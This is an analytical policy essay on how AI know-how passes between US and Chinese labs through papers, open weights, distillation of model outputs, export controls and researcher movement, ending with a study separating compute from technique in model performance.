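US labs used to publish how they trained their models. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gave the model's size, its learning rate and the share of training text from each source. Its report on GPT-4, three years later, gave none of this, citing competition and safety. By 2024, OpenAI would not even name the algorithm behind o1. Meta kept publishing details for longer. Its 2024 paper on Llama 3 even reported the number of unexpected interruptions, 419 in 54 days of training. The leading US labs still publish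 long reports on their models, but these mostly cover what a model can do and how the company tested its safety.

Chinese labs publish much more about training than US labs. DeepSeek's report on V4.1-Flash, for example, includes settings as detailed as the learning rate. The R1 paper also lists approaches that failed, which can save other researchers time.

Papers rarely come with their training data, so other teams still have to collect and filter trillions of tokens. Papers also leave out small settings, which is partly why other teams got R1's method working in days but took weeks to match DeepSeek's scores.

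Chinese papers also help the leading US labs. A closed US lab can read DeepSeek's report, try the method with far more compute and keep the results private. Outsiders can't measure how much the US labs borrow this way, because those labs no longer describe their methods.

Researchers in the two countries rarely write papers together. WIRED analysed more than 5,000 papers from NeurIPS 2025 and found that about 3%, or roughly 150, involved both US and Chinese institutions, according to The Deep View's *Chinese open-source AI draws U.S. demand* (2026). About three quarters of the conference's authors work in one of the two countries. The count goes by institution, so it leaves out informal contact and papers that Chinese researchers in America write with their American colleagues. Still, most written know-how that passes between the two countries probably spreads through reading rather than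 joint work.

The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026) recounts how the US government has restricted joint research with Chinese entities, especially in advanced AI. In late March 2026 the foundation that runs NeurIPS announced that it would not review or publish papers from institutions under US sanctions and trade restrictions, which caused an uproar among researchers. Such a rule would do very little to the replication lag, because excluded institutions could still post their papers online and their researchers could still read everyone else's. It would mainly hurt the conference and Americans who rely on its reviewers to sort good Chinese work from bad.

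Lab secrecy is a stronger barrier, but the o1 case suggests that it doesn't hold for long once a company has shown what its method can do. It also holds back American academics, who can't build on methods they never see.

### Open weights and code

Anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model, train it further, read the exact probability it gives every possible next token, and study what happens inside it. But the weights don't show how the developers chose and filtered the training data, or which designs they tried and dropped.

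DeepSeek estimated that training V3 cost about $5.6 million in rented chips and that turning it into R1 cost another $294,000. A team that starts from the downloaded V3 base model therefore avoids about 95% of the combined cost (5.6 ÷ 5.9), as well as the failed experiments that came before.

Anyone can download an open-weight model on the day it is released, but not everyone has the hardware to run it. Moonshot says Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters (Johnson 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic's Fable*). Even at half a byte per parameter, the model takes up 1.4 terabytes, and at least ten Nvidia H200 chips are needed to hold it in memory. University groups mostly work with much smaller models.

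Open weights first went from the United States to China, where many labs built their early models on Llama, but they now go mostly the other way. Meinhardt and colleagues report that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of Hugging Face downloads between August 2024 and August 2025, and US developers for 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of new models made by modifying an existing one started from a Chinese model. Downloads are only a rough measure of use, because one automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times, while a company serving a model to a million customers may download it once.

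Chinese and US researchers use each other's open models. WIRED counted more than 100 NeurIPS papers from Chinese institutions in which Llama was a key element, and more than 60 papers by US authors that involved Qwen models. The papers were due in May 2025, before Qwen overtook Llama in downloads, so the count probably understates how much American academics use Chinese models now.

US companies also use Chinese open-weight models. Anysphere, the San Francisco company behind the coding assistant Cursor, built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. In April 2026, two US House committees wrote to Anysphere and announced a joint investigation into the use of Chinese models in American products.

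The leading US labs gain little from starting with a Chinese model that is months behind their own. American start-ups and universities gain more, because they can't afford to pre-train a large model. By December 2025, 22 releases from five Chinese labs ranked above the best US open-weight model on Arena. Chinese labs also build on each other's releases, which saves each of them from paying for some experiments of its own. Moonshot, for example, adapted DeepSeek-V3's architecture for Kimi K2.

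Chinese developers have so far been removing restrictions on their models. Alibaba limited some versions of Qwen2.5 to research use, and DeepSeek's original license for V3 restricted redistribution and large-scale commercial use. In 2025 both companies switched to standard licenses that allow almost anything. Meinhardt and colleagues explain that open release earns researchers credibility abroad and that the success of open models pressures rivals to follow. Even Baidu, whose chief executive had been one of China's strongest advocates of closed models, released its Ernie 4.5 models openly in June 2025.

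Pressure for new limits comes from Washington. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that the release of Kimi K3 set off a debate about whether the United States should ban Chinese open models. *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (The Star, 2026) describes a milder bill, moving through Congress in September, that would promote American open models and publicize the risks of Chinese ones.

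Neither measure would lengthen the Chinese lag, because neither affects what a Chinese lab can read, download or build. A ban would mostly hurt Americans. The researchers behind those 60 or so Qwen papers would have to redo their work on other models, and companies like Anysphere would have to find another base model or pay a closed lab.

### What a model's answers can teach another model

Distillation saves the student model's developers from finding good answers themselves. If their model solves a certain kind of problem on 1% of its attempts, they need about 100 attempts to get one correct solution to train on. If they can query a model that succeeds 80% of the time, they need 1.25 attempts on average. They also get clear working for the weaker model to imitate, instead of a lucky answer that may rest on bad reasoning.

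DeepSeek compared two ways of training the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model. RL alone brought it to 47% on AIME 2024, while fine-tuning it on about 800,000 examples prepared with R1, without RL, brought it to 72.6%. For a small model, training on a stronger model's outputs was simpler and far more effective than RL alone.

A teacher model can also write the problems for reinforcement learning, or grade a student model's attempts where no program can check them.

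A teacher model's answers don't show how its developers chose their data or kept a large training run stable. Developers who train a student model on those answers will need that knowledge to build a model that can do things the teacher can't. The student also improves mainly on the kinds of tasks its developers thought to ask the teacher about.

A student model can't surpass its teacher through imitation alone. Training on the teacher's text lowers the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the student gives each token, and that average is lowest when the student matches the teacher's probabilities for every possible continuation. A perfect imitator of a teacher with 80% accuracy will therefore also be right 80% of the time. Developers can improve on that by training only on answers that have been checked as correct, or by adding RL afterwards, but the extra ability then comes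 from the checking. They can also combine several teachers, as DeepSeek did with its specialists for V4, and the result may be better overall than any single teacher.

Rivals cannot train on a model's answers until they have access to it, so they could not copy Mythos Preview this way during the weeks when only Anthropic's staff could use it. Once a model is available, a prepared team can start collecting answers within hours.

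### The accusations

The United States and its labs accused four Chinese companies of distillation in 2026. OpenAI told the House committee on China in a February memo that DeepSeek was training on its models' outputs. Later that month, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic later made a similar accusation against Alibaba. The table gives Anthropic's figures, including those for Alibaba as reported by Johnson.

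| Lab accused | Exchanges with Claude | Skills targeted, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers for RL, rewording politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, tool use |
| Alibaba | 28.8 million in six weeks | – |

Anthropic accepts that distillation is a legitimate and common way for labs to make smaller versions of their own models. It objects that these companies broke its terms of service and its ban on use in China. It says it traced each campaign to the lab behind it with high confidence, partly by matching account data to named researchers. MiniMax's campaign was still running when Anthropic found it. When Anthropic released a new Claude model, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to that model within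 24 hours.

In July, Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science and technology office, wrote that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model to develop Kimi K3. He didn't explain how the government knew. Moonshot did not respond to Johnson's request for comment. The closest DeepSeek has come to responding to the 2026 accusations is its earlier admission that V3's training data included some OpenAI answers from the web.

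If Moonshot trained K3 on answers from Anthropic's Fable 5, those answers could have shaped only the last part of post-training. Moonshot released K3 only 37 days after Anthropic released Fable 5, and a model of K3's size must have finished most of its pre-training well before then. For some of those 37 days, the US government also barred all foreigners from using Fable. Moonshot could still have trained on older Claude models for much longer, which is what Anthropic alleged in February.

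Nathan Lambert argues that people exaggerate the effect of distillation on Chinese models. He thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges are too few to have made much difference, and that using another model's answers well takes substantial research.

The numbers support him on DeepSeek, but less clearly on the others. Assuming a generous 10,000 tokens per exchange, DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to 1.5 billion tokens, and V4.1-Flash's training text was 30,000 times as large. But fine-tuning needs much less data. R1's main fine-tuning set had about 800,000 examples. DeepSeek's exchanges would equal about a fifth of that, MiniMax's 16 times that and Alibaba's 36 times. Those are large collections for post-training, and MiniMax's quick switch to a new model suggests that it valued them. Some exchanges were probably tests or failures, though, and many of DeepSeek's were grades rather than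 worked answers.

Anthropic goes further, arguing that the rapid progress of Chinese labs depends "in significant part" on American models, but it gives no measurement of how much any model improved. It also has an interest in the answer because it competes with these labs and supports chip export controls, which look less effective if Chinese labs are catching up by themselves. The R1 case counts against the strong version of Anthropic's claim, because OpenAI had hidden nearly all of o1's reasoning from rivals. A convincing test would train one base model twice, with and without Claude's answers, and compare the results, but none of the accused labs has published such a test.

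Distillation probably saves a follower weeks or months of work building training data, especially for agents, where good examples are expensive. The follower still has to get the base model and the engineering from somewhere else.

### American limits on model outputs

Congress has several bills on distillation. The main one is the U.S. House of Representatives' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), which two Republicans introduced on 15 April. The Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it a week later, and the White House issued a memorandum on distillation the next day, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence* (2026). Congress had not passed the bill by mid-November 2026, when Hansen's *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (2026) urged it to do so. The bill covers only closed, American-owned models, so it wouldn't apply to training on Llama's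 outputs.

The bill would require the government to assess these campaigns and publish a list of the companies responsible. It would also authorize the government to sanction those companies and add them to the Entity List, which names organizations that need a license to receive US technology. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill, argues that distillation lets China get around chip controls by copying closed models instead of training its own.

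Two later bills have support from both parties. In August, Senator Bill Hagerty and colleagues introduced the BLADE Act in the Senate (Office of Senator Bill Hagerty (2026), in *Hagerty, Colleagues Introduce the Blocking Large-Scale Adversarial Distillation Efforts (BLADE) Act*). In October, House members proposed that the federal standards agency write guidance for companies on countering distillation (Johnson (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

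Sanctions alone would probably not lengthen the lag much. The US government put Z.ai, then called Zhipu, on the Entity List in January 2025, and the company has kept releasing competitive models since. Listing could still hurt a lab by cutting off its access to chips. *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), from the US think tank IAPS, argues that the White House memorandum needs further policy on the link between distillation and access to advanced chips.

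Hansen argues that the bill would give American labs more time to develop their models safely by delaying Chinese ones. But if Congress defines the offence too broadly, the law could discourage legitimate research in the US. Maldonado (2026), in *How to Fix the AI Model Theft Bill Before It Becomes Law*, supports the bill's aim but wants changes to prevent this. Academics who test closed models also send them thousands of similar questions, and some train small models on the answers to see what carries over. They may stop this work if they can't tell whether it is legal.

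The labs' own rules take effect faster than any law. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, though Lambert found Chinese developers using it anyway. Anthropic has also built systems to detect distillation, tightened identity checks and begun work on making Claude's outputs less useful for training other models. Hiding the full chain of thought, as OpenAI did with o1, withholds the most valuable part of an answer.

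Some evidence suggests that such defences have begun to work. According to Radar Digital's *US restrictions delay Z.ai and Moonshot AI models* (2026), anti-distillation protections and shortages of advanced chips may push Z.ai's GLM-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K4 into 2027, and Moonshot estimates that the time between its major releases could double. If a lab releases a model every 12 months instead of every six, and each release is as close to the frontier as before, its average lag grows by three months, because its newest model is on average six months old instead of three. Other Chinese labs' releases would fill part of that gap. Moonshot's estimate also combines the effects of chip shortages and anti-distillation protections, so it doesn't show how much blocking distillation alone would slow releases.

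Restrictions on US models also burden American researchers. Anthropic's stricter checks apply to educational accounts, security research programs and start-ups, and hidden reasoning is hard to study. A team that wants to train openly on a strong model's answers now has good reason to choose a Chinese model, as the K2-Horizon team did with DeepSeek and Kimi.

In June 2026 the US government briefly imposed a much stricter measure, an export-control directive that forced Anthropic to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5, according to Kumar's *Govt To Double Down On Indigenous AI Infra Development* (2026). It had lifted the controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by 1 July, after a review (webindia123, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5*, 2026). If it worked, a lasting ban of this kind could delay distillation more than any of the bills. But a rule based on nationality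 also excludes foreign researchers in the United States, where about two thirds of NeurIPS authors took their first degree abroad. It also alarms friendly countries. India's government responded by starting work on AI infrastructure it would control itself.

### China's draft export controls

On 16 October 2026 China proposed adding 23 AI technologies to its list of technologies that companies may not export or may export only with a license. In July, officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The October draft turned out to be fairly permissive.

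In *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (凤凰网, 2026), China's commerce ministry explains how the rules would treat each channel. Technology that is already public through papers or open-source releases falls outside the controls. New open-source releases of listed AI technology would need a license, but the ministry would grant it automatically, more or less on application. The same applies to joint research that uses foreign resources. Foreign customers could keep using restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces without a license, but installing a restricted model on a customer's computers abroad would count as an export.

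The public comment period ended on 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they export anything on the draft list. ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026) quotes a social media account linked to the state broadcaster as saying that the two companies have already registered and obtained the right to release models openly and license them abroad.

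These rules would hardly affect the Chinese lag directly, because they cover transfers out of China. A lab in Beijing could still share a method with one in Hangzhou and read whatever Americans publish. The rules could affect the lag indirectly, because Chinese labs learn from each other largely through public releases. If licensing became slow or unpredictable, some labs might stop releasing their models, and their Chinese rivals would lose as much as foreigners would. Automatic licenses make that unlikely for now, but the ministry could tighten them later.

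The sections on data could be more of a burden. According to the same account, the draft would ban the export of large models trained on "core data", which Chinese law treats as most important to national security. It would also restrict those trained on "important data", whatever their size. A lab that has gathered trillions of tokens from the web may find it hard to show that none of them falls into either category.

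Chinese labs have started to adjust to draft rules that would ban exports of AI that generates malicious code and restrict AI that helps find software flaws. Business Standard's *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (2026) reports that new models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have weaker offensive hacking abilities and stronger defensive ones. Hacking makes up a fifth of CAISI's overall comparison, so these models may look further behind in that comparison even if their makers know as much as before.

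## How know-how moves with people

An engineer who changes jobs brings skills that aren't contained in any paper, model file or set of answers. The best evidence that these skills matter comes from technologies older than AI. Sociologists could interview nearly everyone who tried to copy those technologies, and it was obvious whether each attempt had worked.

### Lasers and bombs

In early 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser it had kept secret for two years. The equipment was cheap, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) interviewed people at the seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. Those who succeeded had visited or phoned a laboratory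 that already had one, or had taken on someone who had worked there. He traced the know-how through 12 links, four of which were long-term moves of people.

Collins described one cause of failure in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). If the wire between a large capacitor and the top electrode was too long, its inductance stopped the laser from working. A circuit diagram shows which parts connect but not where to put them, so people who worked from the diagram naturally left the heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the wire too long. Those who had seen a working laser built a frame to hold the capacitor up near the electrode.

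Visits often weren't enough, because the people who had built the first lasers didn't know which details mattered. One laboratory failed to machine its electrodes to the precise curve it had been given, while an American one used banister rail with complete success. Competition also made people guarded. One scientist told Collins he always gave visitors "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth".

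*Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) similarly argues that if atomic bomb designers retire without training successors, a country would have to partly reinvent the weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi's newspaper article *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* recounts that the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a sketch, measurements and a detailed description of the American bomb in June 1945. Soviet designers still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to make the original.

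Comparing the Soviet and American bomb projects is a weak test of tacit knowledge, since the Soviets also had to produce plutonium in a country that the war had devastated. Britain also took longer than the Americans, even though several of its scientists had worked on the American bomb, so a few experienced people couldn't make up for missing industry. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an experiment where an American weapons laboratory asked three physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified sources. They succeeded, but they didn't have to build it.

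### Where AI is different

Anyone can copy a program exactly, while each laser builder had to start again with local parts. Small AI experiments are also quick and cheap to repeat, so an outsider can try many settings until one works.

Raff (2019), in *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research*, tried to rebuild the methods in 255 papers from 1984 to 2017 without looking at the authors' code. He succeeded with 162 papers, or 63.5%, generally counting an attempt as a success if his own program confirmed at least 75% of a paper's claims. He left out papers by friends and colleagues, so the kind of personal contact that Collins found essential can't explain this success rate.

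Help from authors still mattered. *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports a success rate in Raff's data of 85% when authors helped and 4% when they didn't reply. It cautions that authors may have been more willing to help if they knew their results would hold up, so the gap probably overstates the value of helping. Raff contacted authors by email, so they could evidently write down what he was missing once asked.

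MacKenzie and Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, allow that people may be unable to put some tacit knowledge into words. But much of what is missing from ordinary AI papers seems to be knowledge that the authors could have written down but didn't. Replication still often fails. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Open Science in AI* (2024) reports attempts to replicate 22 AI studies, of which six succeeded fully and five partly.

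Large training runs are more like lasers, because they cost too much to repeat many times. Mistakes in training are also harder to notice than mistakes in building a laser. A working TEA laser could make the laboratory wall smoke, so researchers could easily tell that it worked. A model trained with a small error still answers questions, just a little worse, and its developers may never notice the error. The ByteDance team that reproduced R1's method knew it was 17 points short only because DeepSeek had published a score for comparison.

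AI may also help people write down more of what they know. *Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) presents language models as a promising way to study experts' decisions and explain the knowledge behind them. If that worked for the decisions engineers make during training runs, a lab could teach newcomers faster. A departing employee could also copy the explanations in seconds.

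### What companies learn by hiring

When a company gains know-how that its recruits learned at a previous employer, economists call it "learning by hiring". *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) models how people acquire such know-how. In the model, novices learn by working beside experts and give their labour in exchange, because they can't credibly promise a share of their future earnings. Interns at Chinese labs make much the same exchange, and the labs can't stop them from using the skill elsewhere afterwards.

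Two recent studies use online career records to look for the effects of such moves: *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, October 2026) and *AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, November 2025). Both identify AI workers by searching job titles and descriptions for keywords.

| | Li, Zheng and colleagues | Wang, Feng and Sun |
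|---|---|---|
| Job records | About 535 million | About 460 million |
| Period | 2010 to 2022 | 2010 to 2023 |
| Hiring companies | Listed firms based in the US, Europe and Southeast Asia | 3,502 listed US firms |
| Outcome measured | Mainly the firm's market valuation | Mainly sales, given labour, capital and materials |

Li, Zheng and colleagues give each firm a score based on where its recruits come from, using PageRank, the method Google developed to rank web pages. A firm scores highly if it attracts people from other firms that score highly. For example, if a quarter of the AI workers leaving Microsoft joined Amazon, Amazon would receive a quarter of Microsoft's score, multiplied by 0.85.

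They found that a one-standard-deviation rise in a firm's (logged) score was associated with a valuation about 2.3% higher the next year, after controlling for the size of its AI workforce. They also matched about 136 firms that had jumped sharply in the ranking with similar firms that hadn't. The firms that jumped were worth about 10% more afterwards, though the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1% to 21%. The evidence for higher profits was weaker.

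Good prospects attract both investors and ambitious engineers to a company, so its valuation can rise without anybody learning anything. Li, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from access to knowledge.

For each firm, Wang and colleagues average the AI share of staff at the companies its AI recruits came from, weighted by the number of recruits from each. If a company hires three AI workers from a firm where 4% of the staff do AI and one from a firm where 0.4% do, its "AI pool" is 3.1% (0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 0.4). They report an effect of around 0.5%. If that figure is read as a coefficient in their equation, doubling the pool is associated with about 0.35% more sales (2^0.005 ≈ 1.0035). The effect is small, but AI workers were only about 0.2% of the workforce.

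The association largely disappeared when Wang and colleagues allowed for how the source firms were organised. The gains came from hiring people who had worked at firms that had few layers of management or ran many experiments. They conclude that such workplaces produce versatile people who can apply their knowledge elsewhere.

The measure of flatness casts doubt on this explanation. It is a firm's total staff divided by its number of management levels, which can't exceed 12. A company with 120,000 employees and 12 levels therefore scores 10,000, while a start-up with 60 employees and six levels scores 10. The firms that count as flat in the data may simply be the large ones.

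Wang and colleagues also tried to rule out the possibility that good firms just hire good people. A non-compete clause bars an employee from joining a rival for some time after leaving, and US states enforce such clauses to different degrees. These differences affect who can move but shouldn't directly affect the hiring firm's productivity, so they used them to isolate the effect of hiring. They got similar results, and did so again when they excluded firms based in California, which bans non-competes. But firms elsewhere that manage to recruit from California may still be unusually good. The main analysis also compares firms within an industry, not each firm with its own past, so lasting differences in quality could account for part of the result.

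Neither study covers Chinese companies as employers, and OpenAI and Anthropic weren't listed at the time. The studies make it plausible that know-how moves with AI workers, but they don't follow any particular method from one firm to another.

### What three researchers could have carried

Yang Zhilin finished his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in 2019, after four years. According to The Straits Times' *Why the US is losing Chinese AI stars* (2026), he had interned at Google and Meta, and Apple wanted to hire him. He went back to China instead and later founded Moonshot. His supervisor recalled that Yang thought he would always regret not trying to start a company.

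His doctoral research included ways for language models to handle longer texts, and Moonshot's Kimi first became known for reading very long documents, so his American training plausibly shaped the company. But he and his co-authors had published that research, so anyone in Beijing could read it. He also left the United States more than three years before ChatGPT appeared, so he can't have brought home the recipe for a modern frontier model. He could instead have brought judgement about which problems to work on, along with contacts and a reputation that helped him raise money and recruit.

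Yao Shunyu is more likely to have brought recent knowledge with him. KrASIA reports that he left OpenAI for Tencent, which made him its chief AI scientist. Before joining OpenAI, he co-wrote a well-known paper on ReAct, a method in which a model alternates between reasoning and using tools. Tencent could have learned that method from the paper without hiring him. But at OpenAI he could also have seen which experiments failed and how the company organised its work, and even someone who scrupulously keeps secrets can't forget which ideas failed.

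No public record shows what Yao told his new colleagues. Even if Tencent's models improved quickly after he arrived, his know-how might not be the reason, because companies often give a new chief scientist more chips and staff.

Guo Daya, a core contributor to R1, moved from DeepSeek to ByteDance in April 2026. ByteDance had published its own improved version of R1's training method 13 months earlier, so it probably hired him for his judgement, or for his experience with work that DeepSeek hadn't published.

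Anthropic is a clearer example from within the United States, because its founders left OpenAI as a group. Several of them had worked on GPT-3. They built a competing frontier lab within a few years, which would have been very hard for a team that had never trained a large model. They also raised billions of dollars, so experience wasn't the only reason they succeeded. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had earlier worked for Baidu in Silicon Valley, so experience gained at a Chinese company has also reached American labs.

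Job changes are common enough to spread know-how widely, and a firm's lead in attracting people can be short. Li, Zheng and colleagues found that only 73% of the US firms in the top tenth for AI recruitment were still in it a year later, compared with 91% for recruitment into other kinds of work.

### Conferences, calls and messages

Researchers can also pass on know-how without changing jobs. About 25,000 people attended NeurIPS in San Diego in 2025, and KrASIA found ByteDance, Ant Group, Taobao and the video platform Kuaishou recruiting there. Researchers can talk about their work in public at a recruiter's stand, and a candidate who describes a project in an interview may reveal something useful even without getting the job.

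Such talk is probably most useful for learning what didn't work. Papers rarely mention failures, but a friend at another lab can save someone a month of experiments by mentioning one. The sociologist Mark Granovetter, whose work Collins cites, argued that casual acquaintances are especially good at spreading ideas between groups, because close friends tend to know the same people. If he is right, a former classmate at a rival lab could matter more than a regular collaborator.

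Physical presence may matter less in AI than it did for lasers, since two engineers can look at the same code or loss curve on a video call. Collins thinks remote meetings work reasonably well only among people who already know each other. In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), he describes Russian measurements of sapphire crystals that other scientists first repeated about 20 years later, and stresses the importance of personal contact and trust. Chinese students who meet in an American doctoral programme, or as interns in Beijing, can build that trust and keep in touch online for years.

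It would be very difficult to measure how much know-how passes this way. Collins warned that scientists often forget who gave them an idea, and people who have shared a company's secrets have good reason not to mention it.

### American barriers

The oldest current US barrier is a proclamation President Trump issued in May 2020. It denies student and exchange visas to Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to institutions that support China's "military-civil fusion" policy, under which civilian research also serves the armed forces. Undergraduates are exempt.

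The security argument for such a rule is that a researcher who returns to a military laboratory can take home years of American training, which no later export control can recover. But if the applicants refused were like earlier Chinese doctoral graduates, the United States would lose about 84 researchers who would have stayed for every 16 it kept from taking their training abroad. People with military ties may well be more likely to return, which makes a narrow rule easier to defend than a broad one.

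The administration has also begun revoking the visas of Chinese students with ties to their government, KrASIA reports. A student at the University of Florida who works on sensors with military uses was unsure whether to seek permanent residency and a job at an American defence company. Screening people for sensitive jobs makes sense, but an unpredictable process can put off people who would have passed.

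Stan reports that the administration has proposed a $103,265 fee for new H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreigners. That is about 35% of the first-year salary in OpenAI's graduate research cohort. A leading lab can afford the fee for someone it really wants, but a start-up or a university may not be able to. The fee does not improve security, because it depends on the visa and not on what the person knows. If it applied to foreigners already studying in the United States, it could even push them to leave just after finishing their training.

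The argument that US limits help Chinese labs depends on China having good jobs. Without them, stricter visas would mostly send people to Canada or Europe. A Chinese student at Princeton told KrASIA that uncertainty about the US government made a job at ByteDance more attractive, and that frontier work was now possible in China too. Easier visas wouldn't keep everyone, because some people go home for the opportunity alone, as Yang did in 2019.

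Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment concedes that nobody knows how many Chinese researchers engage in economic espionage. But he estimates that Chinese researchers do a quarter to a third of US AI research, and he finds it hard to imagine that losses from theft could match that contribution. His comparison is persuasive for the average researcher. Security officials worry more about rare cases, because one person who copied a frontier model's weights could do more damage than thousands of ordinary employees could. Restricting access to weights inside a lab guards against such theft more directly than a visa rule does, and it works against insiders of any nationality.

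Trade-secret law is also better targeted, because it punishes people for taking documents but not for using their general skill. In March 2024 US prosecutors charged Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the chips and software Google uses to train AI. A jury convicted him in January 2026. The files were codified knowledge, so the case shows that theft happens but offers little evidence about tacit skill. Prosecution also comes after the loss. And if researchers think prosecutors suspect them because of where they were born, even innocent ones may leave.

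### Chinese barriers

China has tightened its controls on people leaving. Earlier in 2026 some top AI staff at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, began to need official approval for foreign trips. According to the Taiwanese news site Newtalk, Bloomberg reported in September that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval too, even for short trips. The requirement isn't a blanket ban, and it is unclear how many families it covers. The South Korean site iNews24 notes that such limits used to apply mainly to university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state-owned companies.

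New national exit rules also took effect on 15 September. They let the authorities stop citizens from leaving if they have broken export or technology-transfer rules in a way that could endanger China's industrial or technological security. *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (The New Indian Express, 2026) describes the restrictions as sweeping.

These limits could keep a few important people from joining American companies or talking too freely abroad. But Chinese labs are mostly followers, so their researchers probably learn more at a foreign conference than they give away. The limits may also discourage people from coming home. A Chinese researcher at Google weighing a senior job in Beijing now has to consider that the whole family might need permission to travel. According to the Ukrainian site InternetUA's summary, Bloomberg warned that people with global ambitions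 may have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers. Early departures would hurt labs that depend on young researchers.

Chinese officials became more worried about losing talent after Meta bought Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes an AI agent, for $2 billion. The government made Meta undo the deal. An acquisition can transfer a whole team with its code and shared habits, which is worth much more than one recruit, so reversing this one probably kept more know-how in China than any single travel ban. But the next founder with a similar idea may start the company in Singapore or California, where Beijing would have less power to stop a sale.

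Stan reports that Chinese AI and chip firms are using a gentler way to retain engineers, which is to give them shares. Employees usually receive such shares over several years, so they lose some if they leave early. Share grants don't drive anyone abroad and may attract returnees, but a richer rival can compensate an employee for the lost shares, as ByteDance could probably do for somebody like Guo.

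Chinese law allows non-compete clauses for senior technical staff for up to two years, if the employer pays compensation during that time. California bans such clauses, and Wang and colleagues cite research which found that the ban greatly increased movement between technology companies and helped Silicon Valley form. Individual companies therefore lose some secrets under a ban, but know-how spreads through the industry.

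Two years is also a long time in this field. An engineer who left DeepSeek when R1 came out in January 2025 and waited two years would start at a rival in January 2027. By then, the rival could have learned most of R1's method from published papers. The engineer's general skill would still be useful, but no competing lab in China could have used it during those two years.

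## Compute, technique or people: what explains the lag

Hiring an experienced engineer helps a lab catch up only if the lab lacks experience. It may instead lack chips or a technique that its rivals haven't published. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, tried to measure how much compute and technique each contribute, using data on 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025.

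### Separating scale from technique

They took each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, and corrected it for lucky guesses. They calculated training compute as 6 × parameters × training tokens. Meta's Llama 2 has 70 billion parameters and trained on 2 trillion tokens, so its training took about 8.4 × 10²³ arithmetic operations. They then fitted this equation to all the models:

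ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + remainder

The left side is the log-odds of a correct answer. The period term captures techniques that spread to everybody over time. The developer term, the "secret sauce" of the title, captures whatever lets one company score higher than small developers with the same compute in the same period. The remainder is specific to each model.

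Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. This relation also converts a developer's effect on the log-odds into an equivalent increase in compute. DeepSeek's effect is 0.28, so its technique has the same effect as about 2.3 times the compute (10^(0.28 ÷ 0.79)).

Across all 809 models, compute explained 32% of the variation in scores, the developer 14% and the period about 7%. The other 47% was specific to individual models. Compute matters far more when comparing the best models from different dates. The table breaks down two changes in log-odds, one at the frontier and one among the smallest models that could score at least 15%.

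| Contribution | Best model: Llama 2 70B (30.2%) to GPT-4.5 (84.6%) | Smallest model above 15%: Google's Flan-UL2 (16.6%) to Nvidia's Minitron 4B (18.0%) |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute as Llama 2, and the extra compute alone would have raised the score by more than the actual increase. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80% to 90% of frontier performance to compute. OpenAI hasn't published GPT-4.5's compute, so the 5,000 figure relies on an outside estimate. If it is ten times too high, compute's contribution falls to about 2.1, which is still most of the total. In the other column, developers matched an old score with a fiftieth of the compute, and shared progress and company technique contributed about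 equally to that reduction.

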